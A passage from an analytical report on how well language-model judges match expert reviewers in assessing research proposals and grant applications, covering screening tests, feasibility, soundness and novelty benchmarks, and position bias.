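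For early screening, the most important measure is the share of fundable proposals that a judge would discard at the funder's planned cutoff. A judge can have high overall accuracy and still discard a large share of them. To measure this, a funder can run the judge alongside its normal process for one round, without using its scores to reject anything, and count how many of the eventual winners it would have discarded. The test has to use the full set of raw applications, including the hopeless ones, because the screen is meant to remove those.

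Once the screen is in use, the funder can keep checking it by sending reviewers a random sample of the rejected proposals without telling them that these were rejected. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers find nothing fundable among 100 rejected proposals, the true share of fundable proposals among all those rejected could still be as high as 3%. If a tenth of all applications deserve funding and the judge rejects half of them overall, that 3% would be 15% of the deserving applications.

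UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would begin with a retrospective trial, comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the actual decisions. This is a sensible first step, and it puts no applicant at risk. The trial can show how many funded projects a model would have rejected, but not whether it would have been wrong to reject them. A model that had learned every habit of past panels, readiness included, would agree closely with their decisions. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, the project behind the UK grant study, also plans to simulate adding model scores to the review process and examine the effects on equality and diversity, which would test for at least some of those habits.

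The standard for a screen should also depend on the alternative. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that model scores might replace one of several reviewers, or decide very small grants for which expert time would cost too much relative to the award. Some funders already choose at random among applications of sufficient quality. A judge that is right 57% of the time is better than a lottery as long as its errors don't consistently fall on the same kinds of applicant, since a lottery gives every applicant the same chance.

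### Using a judge to make the final choice

The final choice requires a better judge than screening does, because the candidates are all fairly good and no later stage can catch a mistake. Putting the third-best proposal first could be acceptable in a screen, but in the final choice it means selecting the wrong proposal.

Matching one expert is also too low a standard if a panel currently makes the decision. Three experts who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 78% of the time if their errors are independent, so replacing them with a judge only as accurate as one expert would make decisions worse. Asking the judge three times doesn't solve this, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. When Thelwall and colleagues averaged ten of Gemma's scores instead of five, the correlation with the reviewers' average rose only from 0.24 to 0.26. Going from one human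 reviewer to two independent ones would raise the correlation with real merit by about a quarter.

To justify leaving the final choice to a model, researchers would have to test it on shortlisted proposals and compare it with experts whose scores don't count towards the answer key. They would also have to report how often it picks the panel's first choice and how low the panel ranked its pick when it doesn't. The existing results fall short of this. GPT-4.1 found the best student proposal on 55% of questions, compared with 70% for a reviewer, and Gemma's correlation with individual panellists was 0.14.

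Passing such a test would show that a judge can reproduce a panel's choices, including any that rest on cues they share. Anyone claiming that the judge's choices are at least as good as the panel's would also need execution outcomes for the proposals on which the two disagreed.

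## Clarity, feasibility and soundness: where the two sides agree and part

A single agreement figure can hide large differences in how well a model judge matches experts on separate qualities of a proposal. On the voting platform Ideation Arena, Chen and colleagues asked every expert for separate verdicts on overall quality, novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity, so agreement can be measured on each one.

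### How Ideation Arena works

Chen and colleagues recruited 105 active computer science researchers, from PhD students to professors. The researchers named their fields and some papers they had written or recently studied, and the team used these to choose 2,191 published "seed" papers. For each seed paper, the systems under test received only the titles and abstracts of the works it cites, not the paper itself, and had to propose a new method from them. This meant no system could win through better literature search.

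The 24 entrants were 14 language models and five agent designs, each run on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. An agent design is a program that takes a model through steps such as drafting, criticising and revising. For each vote, the platform drew two proposals written for the same seed paper and showed them in random order to a researcher in the field, without revealing which system wrote each one. This produced over 6,000 comparisons.

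The form has no item for clarity. The closest is specificity, the amount of concrete detail. The feasibility item is about which experimental design is more realistic given current hardware and available data, without relying on datasets that don't exist.

The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings.

| System | Overall | Specificity | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1294 | 1275 | 1181 |
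| AI-Researcher on DeepSeek V3.2 | 1277 | 1232 | 1168 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1221 | 1240 | 1160 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 1100 | 1071 | 1074 |
| AI-Researcher on GPT-4o | 972 | 957 | 985 |
| GPT-4o alone | 830 | 836 | 925 |
| MOOSE-Chem on GPT-4o | 675 | 720 | 774 |

The agent design AI-Researcher raised the overall rating of DeepSeek V3.2 by 177 points, while the other four designs lowered it. But the team had switched off the agents' search tools to keep the comparison even, so these ratings don't show how the agents perform in normal use. The ranking was stable when the team repeatedly dropped half of the researchers at random, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Small trials with four biologists and four physicists put four of the systems in the same order as the computer scientists had.

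### How often model judges matched the experts

Chen and colleagues then showed the pairs to 14 model judges, which had to return all five verdicts at once without explaining them. The scores below are soft accuracies, which give half credit when only one of the judge and the expert declares a tie. The fourth column estimates the average judge's accuracy on pairs where the expert picked a winner, assuming that the judge never declares a tie.

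| Quality | Best judge | Average of 14 | Average, expert ties removed | Judges above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 72.56% | 64.8% | 67% | 13 |
| Specificity | 69.25% | 64.4% | 67% | 13 |
| Novelty | 68.48% | 63.0% | 65% | 13 |
| Significance | 65.68% | 61.6% | 64% | 12 |
| Feasibility | 64.56% | 58.4% | 60% | 3 |

Random guessing would score between 50.6% and 51.9%, so the average judge is not far above chance on feasibility. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best on every quality except specificity, where Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat it.

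Ties explain little of the feasibility gap. Experts called 18% of pairs a tie on feasibility and 11% on overall quality, which pulls the feasibility scores towards 50%, but the gap is about as wide with the ties removed. Noisier expert votes don't seem to explain it either. Experts agreed with each other 53.8% of the time on feasibility and 56.8% on overall quality, a difference of three points, while the average judge's accuracy is more than six points lower on feasibility.

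### Why 56.8% and 72.56% are hard to compare

On overall quality, agreement with experts ranges from 59.5% for GPT-4o, the weakest judge, to 72.56% for the best judge. Agreement among experts is lower, at 56.8%, but it may not be measured on the same scale.

An appendix makes the judges' scale clear. Experts voted for the first proposal 44.43% of the time and for the second 44.95%, and they called the other 10.62% ties. The paper puts random guessing at 50.57%, and this is the result if two ties earn full credit and a one-sided tie earns half:

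$$0.4443^2 + 0.4495^2 + 0.1062^2 + 0.1062 \times 0.8938 = 0.5057$$

The paper says only that ties count as half a vote for each side when measuring agreement between experts. If this is the rule used for the judges, the experts' 56.8% is directly comparable with the judges' scores. If 56.8% counts only identical verdicts, half credit for one-sided ties would raise it to about 66%. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the same votes, which is surprisingly high because, with these tie rates, it would require agreement of at least 77% on the judges' scale.

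| Reading of the expert figures | Experts with each other, on the judges' scale | Judges that score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 56.8% already includes half credit | 56.8% | 14 of 14 |
| 56.8% counts identical verdicts only | About 66% | 2 of 14 |
| Alpha of 0.61 is correct | At least 77% | None |

The first reading is hard to reconcile with the best judge's score. If two experts agree only 56.8% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match a single expert's vote only about 68% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 72.56%. The other two readings lead to opposite conclusions about Gemini. Chen and colleagues conclude that model judges can't reliably reproduce expert preferences. That is fair for judges with scores in the 60s, but their figures don't show whether a second expert would do better.

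### One impression behind five verdicts

The 24 systems' ratings on the five qualities all correlate with one another above 0.95, so it seems odd that judges do so much worse on feasibility than on overall quality.

The explanation is that a rating averages hundreds of votes, while judge accuracy depends on single pairs. Suppose an expert's feasibility verdict matches their overall verdict on 75% of pairs, whichever systems wrote them. A system that wins 80% of its comparisons overall will then win

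$$0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

or 65% of them on feasibility, and a system that wins 20% overall will win 35%. The two sets of ratings will line up almost perfectly. Yet a judge that copied the expert's overall verdict would still be wrong about feasibility on every fourth pair.

The real ratings fit this pattern. The best and worst systems are 619 points apart on overall quality but only 407 on feasibility, the narrowest range of the five. Experts' judgements of feasibility apparently follow their general impression less closely than their other judgements do.

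That impression seems to depend heavily on detail, and overall ratings follow specificity especially closely. When Chen and colleagues read examples from both ends of the ranking, the strong systems' proposals had formulas, algorithms and concrete experimental plans, while the weak ones were short, vague or lacked an analysis of the problem. Length explains only part of the preference, since researchers chose the longer of two proposals from similarly rated systems just 53% to 59% of the time.

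Chen and colleagues attribute the high correlations to a general reasoning ability that improves a system's performance on every criterion. The correlations could equally come from the researchers who compared the proposals. Each researcher gave all five verdicts on the same pair, and someone impressed by a thorough plan may rate it higher on every criterion. Detail can also be real evidence of quality, because an author who has chosen the metrics has probably thought about the experiment. Either way, a judge that rewards detail will match experts quite well on overall quality and specificity, even if it is poor at assessing feasibility.

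This could be tested with the existing votes by scoring the judges' feasibility verdicts only on pairs where the same researcher preferred one proposal overall and the other on feasibility. A judge that merely follows the general impression would do worse than chance on those pairs.

### Whether models can spot an unsound method

Soundness differs from feasibility, because an experiment can be easy to run and still prove nothing. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise such experiments before anyone runs them.

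They began with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from other qualities. They kept papers whose reviewers were reasonably confident and gave similar scores. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4 and unsound if it was 2 or less, and discarded the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reduced each paper to its hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. After checks against the original text, 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals remained.

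A proposal counts as "unsound" if reviewers gave the whole paper a low score; nobody marked its individual flaws. The low score may reflect results that the proposal leaves out. To check for this, 12 machine learning researchers labelled 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

Twelve models classified each proposal under two sets of instructions. The standard set described both categories neutrally, and the strict set required the model to reject a proposal unless its plan was clearly rigorous.

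| Judge and instructions | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 8.2% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With standard instructions, the models approved nearly three quarters of the unsound proposals. Strict instructions mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, rejecting sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The models also approved 65% of the proposals that the 12 researchers had called unsound, so the conference labels alone don't explain the leniency.

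According to counts worked out from the published percentages, the researchers agreed with the conference label on 260 of the 327 proposals (80%). They approved 17 of the 208 that the conference reviewers had scored as unsound (8%) and rejected 50 of the 119 sound ones (42%). On the same proposals and with standard instructions, the models approved 65% of the unsound ones and rejected 17% of the sound ones. The researchers' main mistake was rejecting sound proposals, while the models' was approving unsound ones, so using a model as a first filter would let through many plans that a researcher would stop.

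The models gave only yes-or-no answers, so these results don't show that they rank proposals badly. If the judges' underlying scores follow bell curves, the researchers' error rates imply that, given one proposal from each group, they would pick the sounder one about 87% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure is 83% with standard instructions and 68% with strict ones. Ho and colleagues did not run pairwise comparisons, which would test this without assuming bell curves. The benchmark also leaves out middling proposals, so choosing between two typical ones would be harder.

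### Visible and hidden qualities

One explanation for these results is that only some qualities are visible in the text. A judge can see whether a plan is easy to follow or names its metrics. To know whether the plan will work, the judge needs experience of what tends to go wrong, such as dataset labels turning out to be unusable.

Models might lack this experience because scientists seldom publish failures, so knowledge of what doesn't work stays in laboratory notebooks and people's memories and never enters a model's training data. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, use this to explain why models rarely propose hypotheses of "no effect", but it would apply to judging feasibility too.

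Their own survey gives the idea some support. In it, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science returned 25,139 sets of ratings of AI-written hypotheses based on their own recent papers. When three model judges compared pairs of these hypotheses, they matched the scientists' preference on feasibility 56% to 59% of the time, and on which hypothesis was more likely to be true 60% or 61% of the time. Truth isn't visible on the page either, but the published literature covers what is true much more fully than it covers which experiments failed partway. How well the judges match scientists may therefore depend on whether people have written the relevant knowledge down. The difference is only two to four points, though, and the scientists also rated hypotheses as more feasible when they resembled their own, which the judges had no way of knowing.

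Searching the literature shouldn't help much if the missing knowledge is unpublished, and in *SoundnessBench* it didn't. Ho and colleagues tested the literature-searching evaluator that Moussa and colleagues built. At its most useful setting, it still approved 66% of unsound proposals and rejected 27% of sound ones.

Other evidence fits the explanation less well. If clarity were plain from the text, two strong models should agree about it. But in the study by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict on clarity only 69% of the time, compared with 83% on feasibility. GPT-5.6 Sol found InsightAgents' proposals clearer than AI Scientist-v2's in 77% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 34%.

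The two researchers in that study showed the opposite pattern. They never chose opposite winners on clarity in 30 comparisons, partly because one of them declared so many ties, but they did so five times on feasibility. The models may agree about feasibility because they rely on obstacles that are visible in the plan. In all 309 verdicts that marked InsightAgents down against AI Scientist-v2 on feasibility, the judge's explanation mentioned a practical obstacle in the plan, such as human annotation (53%) or custom equipment (40%). A judge can list such requirements without any experience of running a study, although its explanation may not reveal what drove the verdict.

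A harder problem for the explanation is that models sometimes identify a flaw and still approve the proposal. One unsound proposal in *SoundnessBench* promised a more efficient way to process speech but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the plan as sound. Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged it but suggested the measurements might be "implicitly covered". Ho and colleagues think familiar benchmarks and a good set of comparisons may outweigh the weaknesses a model has already found.

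Models do reject proposals when the flaws are glaring enough. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

Training on expert ratings also helped. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, and it reached 62% accuracy on feasibility in both biology and social science. The best of three existing models trained on general human preferences scored 53% across all fields. So the text contains some clues to what experts consider feasible that ordinary judges don't fully use.

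Experts don't always use their experience either. In Si and colleagues' execution study, the proposal reviewers overlooked heavy computing requirements. Together with experts' liking for detail, this suggests that experts and models both rely on what they can see in a proposal. The experts in *SoundnessBench* were much stricter, perhaps because they only had to judge whether each plan was sound.

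Combined scores can't separate these explanations. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) averaged validity, feasibility, significance and clarity into one quality score. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores correlated at 0.31 with the average of three PhD students' scores. With only 20 ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.66, and the combined score doesn't show which of the four qualities caused the disagreement.

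### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary detail and flaws independently. Researchers could collect plans from projects that failed for a reason nobody has published, and have the original teams write a corrected version of each. They would then write up each version both briefly and in detail, making sure the extra detail didn't reveal the flaw. A second set of plans would contain flaws that anyone can find in the text, like the missing efficiency measure.

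Experts and model judges would compare the flawed and corrected versions without knowing which was which. In some pairs, the flawed version would be more detailed. If experts chose it nearly as often as the models did, both would be judging by detail, and their agreement would be weak evidence of feasibility.

If models lack practical experience, they should do about as well as experts on the visible flaws and much worse on the hidden ones. A short note on how similar projects had failed should then close most of the gap. If the models instead weigh flaws badly, they should also do badly on the visible ones, even after listing them correctly, and the note should make little difference. Telling them to base their verdict on the most serious flaw would then help more. The study would need about 150 pairs of each kind to distinguish a judge that is right 75% of the time from one that is right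 60%. The hardest part would be persuading enough teams to describe their failures.

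## Novelty: why models and experts can reach opposite verdicts

A reader can find an unclear sentence or a missing metric in the proposal itself, but novelty depends on what other people have already written. Two judges reading the same proposal may therefore compare it with different literatures. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, also count a new combination of known parts as novel, so a judge who has found every part in earlier papers must still decide whether combining them was a real advance.

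The word "novelty" also covers several qualities, and an idea can have some without the others. An idea is original if nobody has proposed it, non-obvious if a competent reader wouldn't have thought of it as the next step, and gap-filling if it addresses something that earlier work left open. For example, running an existing method on one more dataset can be original and fill a gap but still be obvious. A judge asked only about "novelty" has to decide how to weigh the three.

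### A test with research questions

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) scored these qualities separately and found that models and experts reached opposite verdicts. They used research questions instead of full proposals so that nobody had to assess a method. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026. For each paper, language models identified the earlier work that most influenced it and the gaps its authors saw in that work. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the questions that the paper answered. Six models read the same earlier work and proposed five questions of their own.

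Two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave each question 0 to 3 points for originality, non-obviousness and gap-filling. In separate scoring, a judge saw one question at a time. In side-by-side scoring, it saw the authors' question together with all five from one model. Either way, a model won if its best question outscored the authors'. Two experts then compared the authors' questions with GPT-5.5's in 50 cases, judging only non-obviousness and without knowing which was which.

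The table shows the results for GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness.

| Judge and format | GPT-5.5 wins | Tie | Authors' question wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, separate | 44.5% | 48.4% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek, separate | 43.3% | 49.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini, side by side | 79.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek, side by side | 53.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini, the experts' 50 cases | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek, the experts' 50 cases | 52% | 30% | 18% |
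| Expert 1 | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Experts sometimes rate AI ideas as more novel than human ones, as the panel in Si and colleagues' 2024 study did, but here both preferred the authors' questions.

Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that side-by-side scoring makes the judges favor generated questions more. If a win requires both judges to agree, it raises GPT-5.5's win rate on non-obviousness from 27.2% to 49.1%. But this effect comes mostly from Gemini. With DeepSeek as the judge, side-by-side scoring lowered GPT-5.5's win rate from 57% to 51% on originality and from 75% to 71% on gap-filling.

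### What the best of five would win by chance

The chance baseline for the judges' win rates is 83% rather than the usual 50%, because the authors' question is compared with the best of five generated ones. If all six questions came from the same distribution and never tied, each would be equally likely to score highest, so the best generated question would win five times in six. Gemini's win rates of 79% and 82% are no higher than that.

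If tied questions share first place equally, the authors' question took 10% to 15% of first places with Gemini as the judge and 14% to 27% with DeepSeek, depending on how many questions tied. Chance would give it 17%. By this measure, Gemini mildly favored GPT-5.5's questions and DeepSeek may not have favored them at all. The true preferences could be stronger, because five questions from one model probably resemble each other. If the five were identical, chance would give the authors' question half of the first places.

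The judges didn't favour every model's questions, either. The authors' question beat all five from Qwen3-30B, the lowest-scoring of the six models, in 40% of cases with Gemini as the judge and 27% with DeepSeek, both well above the one in six expected by chance.

Separate scoring has the same problem. Given the mean and spread of Gemini's non-obviousness scores for the authors' questions, the best of five random draws from those scores would average at least 2.0, while GPT-5.5's best question averaged 1.98. GPT-5.5 did better than five such draws could only on gap-filling, with 2.98 against at most 2.94, and it had been instructed to write questions that close gaps.

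The experts seem to have worked in a different format. In the published examples, each chose between the authors' question and one from GPT-5.5, so random choice would favor the authors' question 50% of the time. Expert 1 preferred the authors' question in 39 of the 46 cases with a winner, far too many to be luck. Expert 2 preferred it in 28 of 47, which could easily be luck. The paper doesn't explain how the GPT-5.5 question was chosen from the five. If it was chosen using the model judges' scores, the experts may have seen the questions that those judges overrated most.

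The remaining gap is between two experts who preferred the authors' questions, one strongly and one weakly, and model judges whose opposite preference is mild or unproven. The low case-by-case agreement mostly reflects these overall preferences. Gemini and Expert 1 agreed on only 22% of cases, but two judges with their win rates would agree on about 19% even if their verdicts were otherwise unrelated. All four expert-model pairs agreed two to four percentage points more often than their win rates alone would predict. The experts and models therefore lean in different directions overall, but they don't contradict each other about which generated questions are better.

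*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) used one-on-one comparisons, which avoid the problem. The team paired conference submissions that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each written in one attempt, and assumed that the generated idea in each pair was less novel. A computer science professor then compared 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources and chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. Models and experts can therefore disagree about novelty even in one-on-one comparisons, but these 30 pairs don't show how often, because the team picked mostly pairs that the model had got wrong.

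### Narrow questions

The experts on RQ-Bench complained that many generated questions sounded as if they addressed a gap but were small variations on the earlier paper. One case started from the paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). GPT-5.5 generated a question about what changes AlphaZero would need to play well under one shogi rule. The authors' question was how to build tree search, the technique AlphaZero uses to look ahead, into the training of language models. Both experts chose the authors' question, while both model judges chose GPT-5.5's.

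Similarity of wording didn't explain the complaint, since the authors' questions were worded slightly more like the earlier papers than the generated ones were. Sinhahajari and colleagues had the judges rate how far each question depended on the earlier paper's own method, data or results, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (entirely). On average, the authors' questions scored 0.47, while the least dependent of GPT-5.5's five scored 1.17. In separate scoring, Gemini rated the authors' question broader in 61% of cases and GPT-5.5's broader in 7%, while DeepSeek's figures were 48% and 15%.

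This result is much firmer than the novelty win rates, because GPT-5.5 lost even though the best-of-five rule again helped it. Model judges can evidently recognise a narrow question when asked to, but they don't penalise narrowness when they score novelty.

It is less clear whether the experts were responding to narrowness. In the experts' 50 cases, the judges' choices of the broader question matched Expert 1's verdicts on non-obviousness 72% and 76% of the time, and Expert 2's 46% and 50% of the time. Sinhahajari and colleagues treat this as strong alignment. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases and Expert 2 in 56%. The narrowness scores therefore don't help predict which of the authors' questions the experts liked.

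The instructions also caused some of the narrowness, because they required the models to be specific and ruled out themes from outside the papers provided. A model that followed them could not have moved from AlphaZero to language models, which the AlphaZero paper doesn't discuss. When the team removed these constraints, the dependence score for Gemini's questions fell from 1.00 to 0.47, level with the authors' questions. The Gemini judge's novelty scores also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. The judge may give higher scores for narrowness or for technical detail, since the new instructions also dropped the requirement to be specific.

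The experts still preferred the authors' questions to these broader ones, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%. DeepSeek's scores moved most of the way towards the experts' preferences. It scored the authors' question above all five generated ones in 19 of the 50 cases, more than twice as often as expected if the six were interchangeable.

The experts' preference also needs careful interpretation because a model wrote the "authors' questions" from finished papers that had already succeeded. Human checkers confirmed that the papers answered all 50 of the questions they sampled, but this doesn't mean that the authors started out with those questions. Some of the questions contain the solution. One asks how "a controlled bias via a stepwise process reward model" could improve a method for speeding up language models, and nobody would phrase it that way before having the idea. The experts were therefore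 comparing a question informed by hindsight with one written without it. They may also have drawn on their knowledge of the field, whereas the model judges were told to consider only the background papers.

### Similar reasons, scores in the middle

RQ-Bench relies on preferences between questions. RINoBench, which Schopf and Färber published in March 2026, compares model scores with existing reviewer scores. It has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when the conference asked reviewers to rate novelty separately. The team kept only papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point, and converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They used a language model to condense each paper into a short idea and merge the reviewers' comments into a single explanation.

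Seven models scored the 277 test ideas and explained their scores, using the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers for each idea. They gave mostly 3s and 4s, and none identified any of the 15 ideas at the lowest level. Their average errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points, larger than the 0.86 from answering 3 every time.

Schopf and Färber prefer macro-F1, a measure that doesn't reward safe answers. It rates how well a judge uses each of the five levels, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averages the results. GPT-5 did best with 17.2, which is below the score of about 18.5 that random guessing would get.

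The models' explanations were much better than their scores. By the benchmark's measure, GPT-5 covered 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. These figures are probably too high. The measure counts the points in the model's answer that match the reviewers' explanation, so a model can raise its coverage by repeating a point, and GPT-5 also made about as many extra points as the reviewers made in total. Still, the models clearly noticed much of what the reviewers noticed.

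The same observation can lead to different scores. For example, one idea was to use neural networks to learn Green's functions, a tool for solving differential equations. The reviewers regarded this as known work with a small addition and gave it a 1. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote that the core components were well established, but it called the idea "a somewhat novel synthesis" and gave it a 3.

That example comes from *Think-Probe-Respond*, a follow-up in which Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (August 2026) found the same clustering in six newer models. They argue that a model often has information internally about how novel an idea is but still gives a safe score. Their remedy has three steps. The model first reasons about the idea using verbal descriptions of the five levels, without numbers. A small statistical classifier, trained on the human scores, then predicts the level from the model's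 internal state at the end of that reasoning. Finally, the model receives the prediction and writes an explanation for it.

Across nine open models, the method improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.30% relative to the best alternative for each model. That is a gain of about four points, from roughly 18 to 22, which takes the judges from the level of random guessing to slightly above it. Their predictions also cover the scale more evenly, and several models now recognise some ideas at the lowest level. However, their average error is still 1.0 to 1.1 points, which is worse than always answering 3.

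The results give only weak support to the claim that models' internal states hold more information than their scores reveal. Reading the internal state just after the reasoning began gave an average of 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the end, so the reasoning added about two points. Schopf and colleagues also used the test ideas to show that the end was the best place to read it, which may have inflated the 22.3. The method needs access to a model's internal state, so outsiders can't use it with models that companies offer only as a service.

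Neither study reports ranking agreement, so these models might still do well in pairwise comparison. But an absolute novelty score of 3 or 4 from one of them carries almost no information about how reviewers would score the idea.

### Whether a literature search would end the disagreement

Many systems let the judge search for earlier papers, on the theory that without them it overrates ideas that already exist. The models tested on RINoBench were given the related work and still performed poorly, which suggests that missing papers are only part of the problem.

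Sternlicht and colleagues tested the theory by giving judges five abstracts of related work. This raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and for many judges it changed little or nothing. With unlimited web searches, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.4 did with five abstracts, at about ten times the cost. In one case, a judge had agreed with reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. After its search found a relevant paper on each concept, it reached a worse verdict, dismissing the same idea as a combination of existing ingredients.

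Finding the right paper helps if the judge carefully compares it with the proposal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, rewrote published papers as 380 proposals that looked new and hid each source paper in a small collection. They also collected 400 generated ideas that a good check should accept, parts of which researchers later published.

| Novelty check | Disguised papers caught | Disguised papers still rejected after removing the source | Later-published ideas rejected |
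|---|---|---|---|
| From Si and colleagues' program | 380 of 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| From *Chain of Ideas* | 368 of 380 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Claim by claim | 367 of 380 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from Si and colleagues' program caught every copy but also rejected nearly everything else. The team's own check splits a proposal into separate claims and looks for an earlier match for each before judging the whole. It rejected 1.5% of later-published ideas, compared with 11.8% when the same judge read only the nearest abstracts. However, the same model disguised the papers and judged them, and the checks searched fixed collections, which is easier than finding the right paper in the whole literature.

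Agreement with experts is harder to establish. A survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), cites a literature-searching checker that matched expert labels on 81% of 32 ideas, with a kappa of 0.59. Sternlicht and colleagues ran the same checker on their larger set, where their cheapest plain prompt beat it by at least 8 points. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a panel of judges with literature search reached a correlation of 0.39 with expert novelty ratings on 98 proposals, almost the same as the human baseline. But the difference from that baseline could be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.25, and the team had tuned the search on the same proposals.

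Judges that search for earlier work can also disagree with each other. Kanke had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for earlier versions of 415 proposed experiments. Opus 5.5 labeled 28 of them close variants of existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 115. The kappa between their labels was only 0.27. They may have found different papers or used different thresholds for what counts as a close variant.

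To separate these causes, a study would have to give experts and model judges the same reading. Both would compare proposals in pairs, half with no literature and half with a shared list that includes the closest earlier papers. A librarian or a third expert would compile the list, so that a poor search couldn't spoil the test. In a further condition, the model would search for itself. The organisers would also have to settle on several versions of the instructions in advance, because Sternlicht and colleagues found that deleting one sentence about reviewers' opinions changed GPT-5.4's verdict on more than half of the pairs.

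If missing knowledge causes the disagreement, models and experts should agree more often when they use the shared list of papers, especially on proposals that closely resemble earlier work. If agreement improves with the shared list but not with the model's own search, the problem is the search. If models and experts still disagree after seeing the same papers, they value new combinations or broader questions differently, and better search won't change that. Detecting a rise in agreement from 60% to 70% would take about 350 pairs in each condition. Some of the proposals should be disguised copies of published papers, because those are the only proposals whose novelty verdicts can be plainly wrong.

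## Known biases of model judges and how far they can be corrected

Details unrelated to merit, such as the order of the proposals or which model wrote them, can also change a judge's verdict. If a judge favours whichever proposal it reads first and the order is random, every proposal gains and loses about equally often, so the bias adds noise that more comparisons average out. More comparisons don't correct a preference for long proposals, because the same proposals gain every time.

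### Order effects

Baig and colleagues had 19 models estimate the probability that a researcher preferred a given proposal to another, with the pair shown once in each order. Reversing the order moved the most sensitive model's estimates by 25 percentage points on average. But repeating the question in the same order moved them by about 16 points, so much of the shift is random variation. Fable 5's estimates moved by about 4 points in either test.

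Chen and colleagues reran 11 of their judges on 500 pairs from Ideation Arena with the order within each pair reversed. The table shows results for four of those judges on overall quality.

| Judge | Verdicts unchanged by the swap | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.5% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88.1% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Mistral Large | 70.6% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
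| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs, but its accuracy fell by less than two points. The accuracy ranking of all 11 judges is nearly the same in both orders (Spearman correlation 0.942).

This ranking can stay stable even when verdicts on single pairs shift a lot, because the platform assigned positions at random. Experts preferred the first proposal about as often as the second, so a judge that favours the first position gains about as many correct verdicts as it loses. The 0.942 is therefore not evidence that single verdicts are reliable, and it applies to the ranking of judges, not of the systems that wrote the proposals. Position bias would also largely cancel out in a ranking of systems if each system's proposals came first about half the time. A program that always showed the current favourite first would consistently help or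 handicap it.

The cause of order effects is unclear, but one experiment rules out simple guessing. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and had a language model plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. Judges then picked the sounder version in each of 1,858 pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time in a single order, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in just one order, it had often picked the first proposal both times.

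Another model then compared the judges' explanations with a description of the planted flaw. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct verdict identified the flaw in 92% of cases. So the model could find a flaw in one order and still choose the flawed version in the other. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how a model assesses the original.

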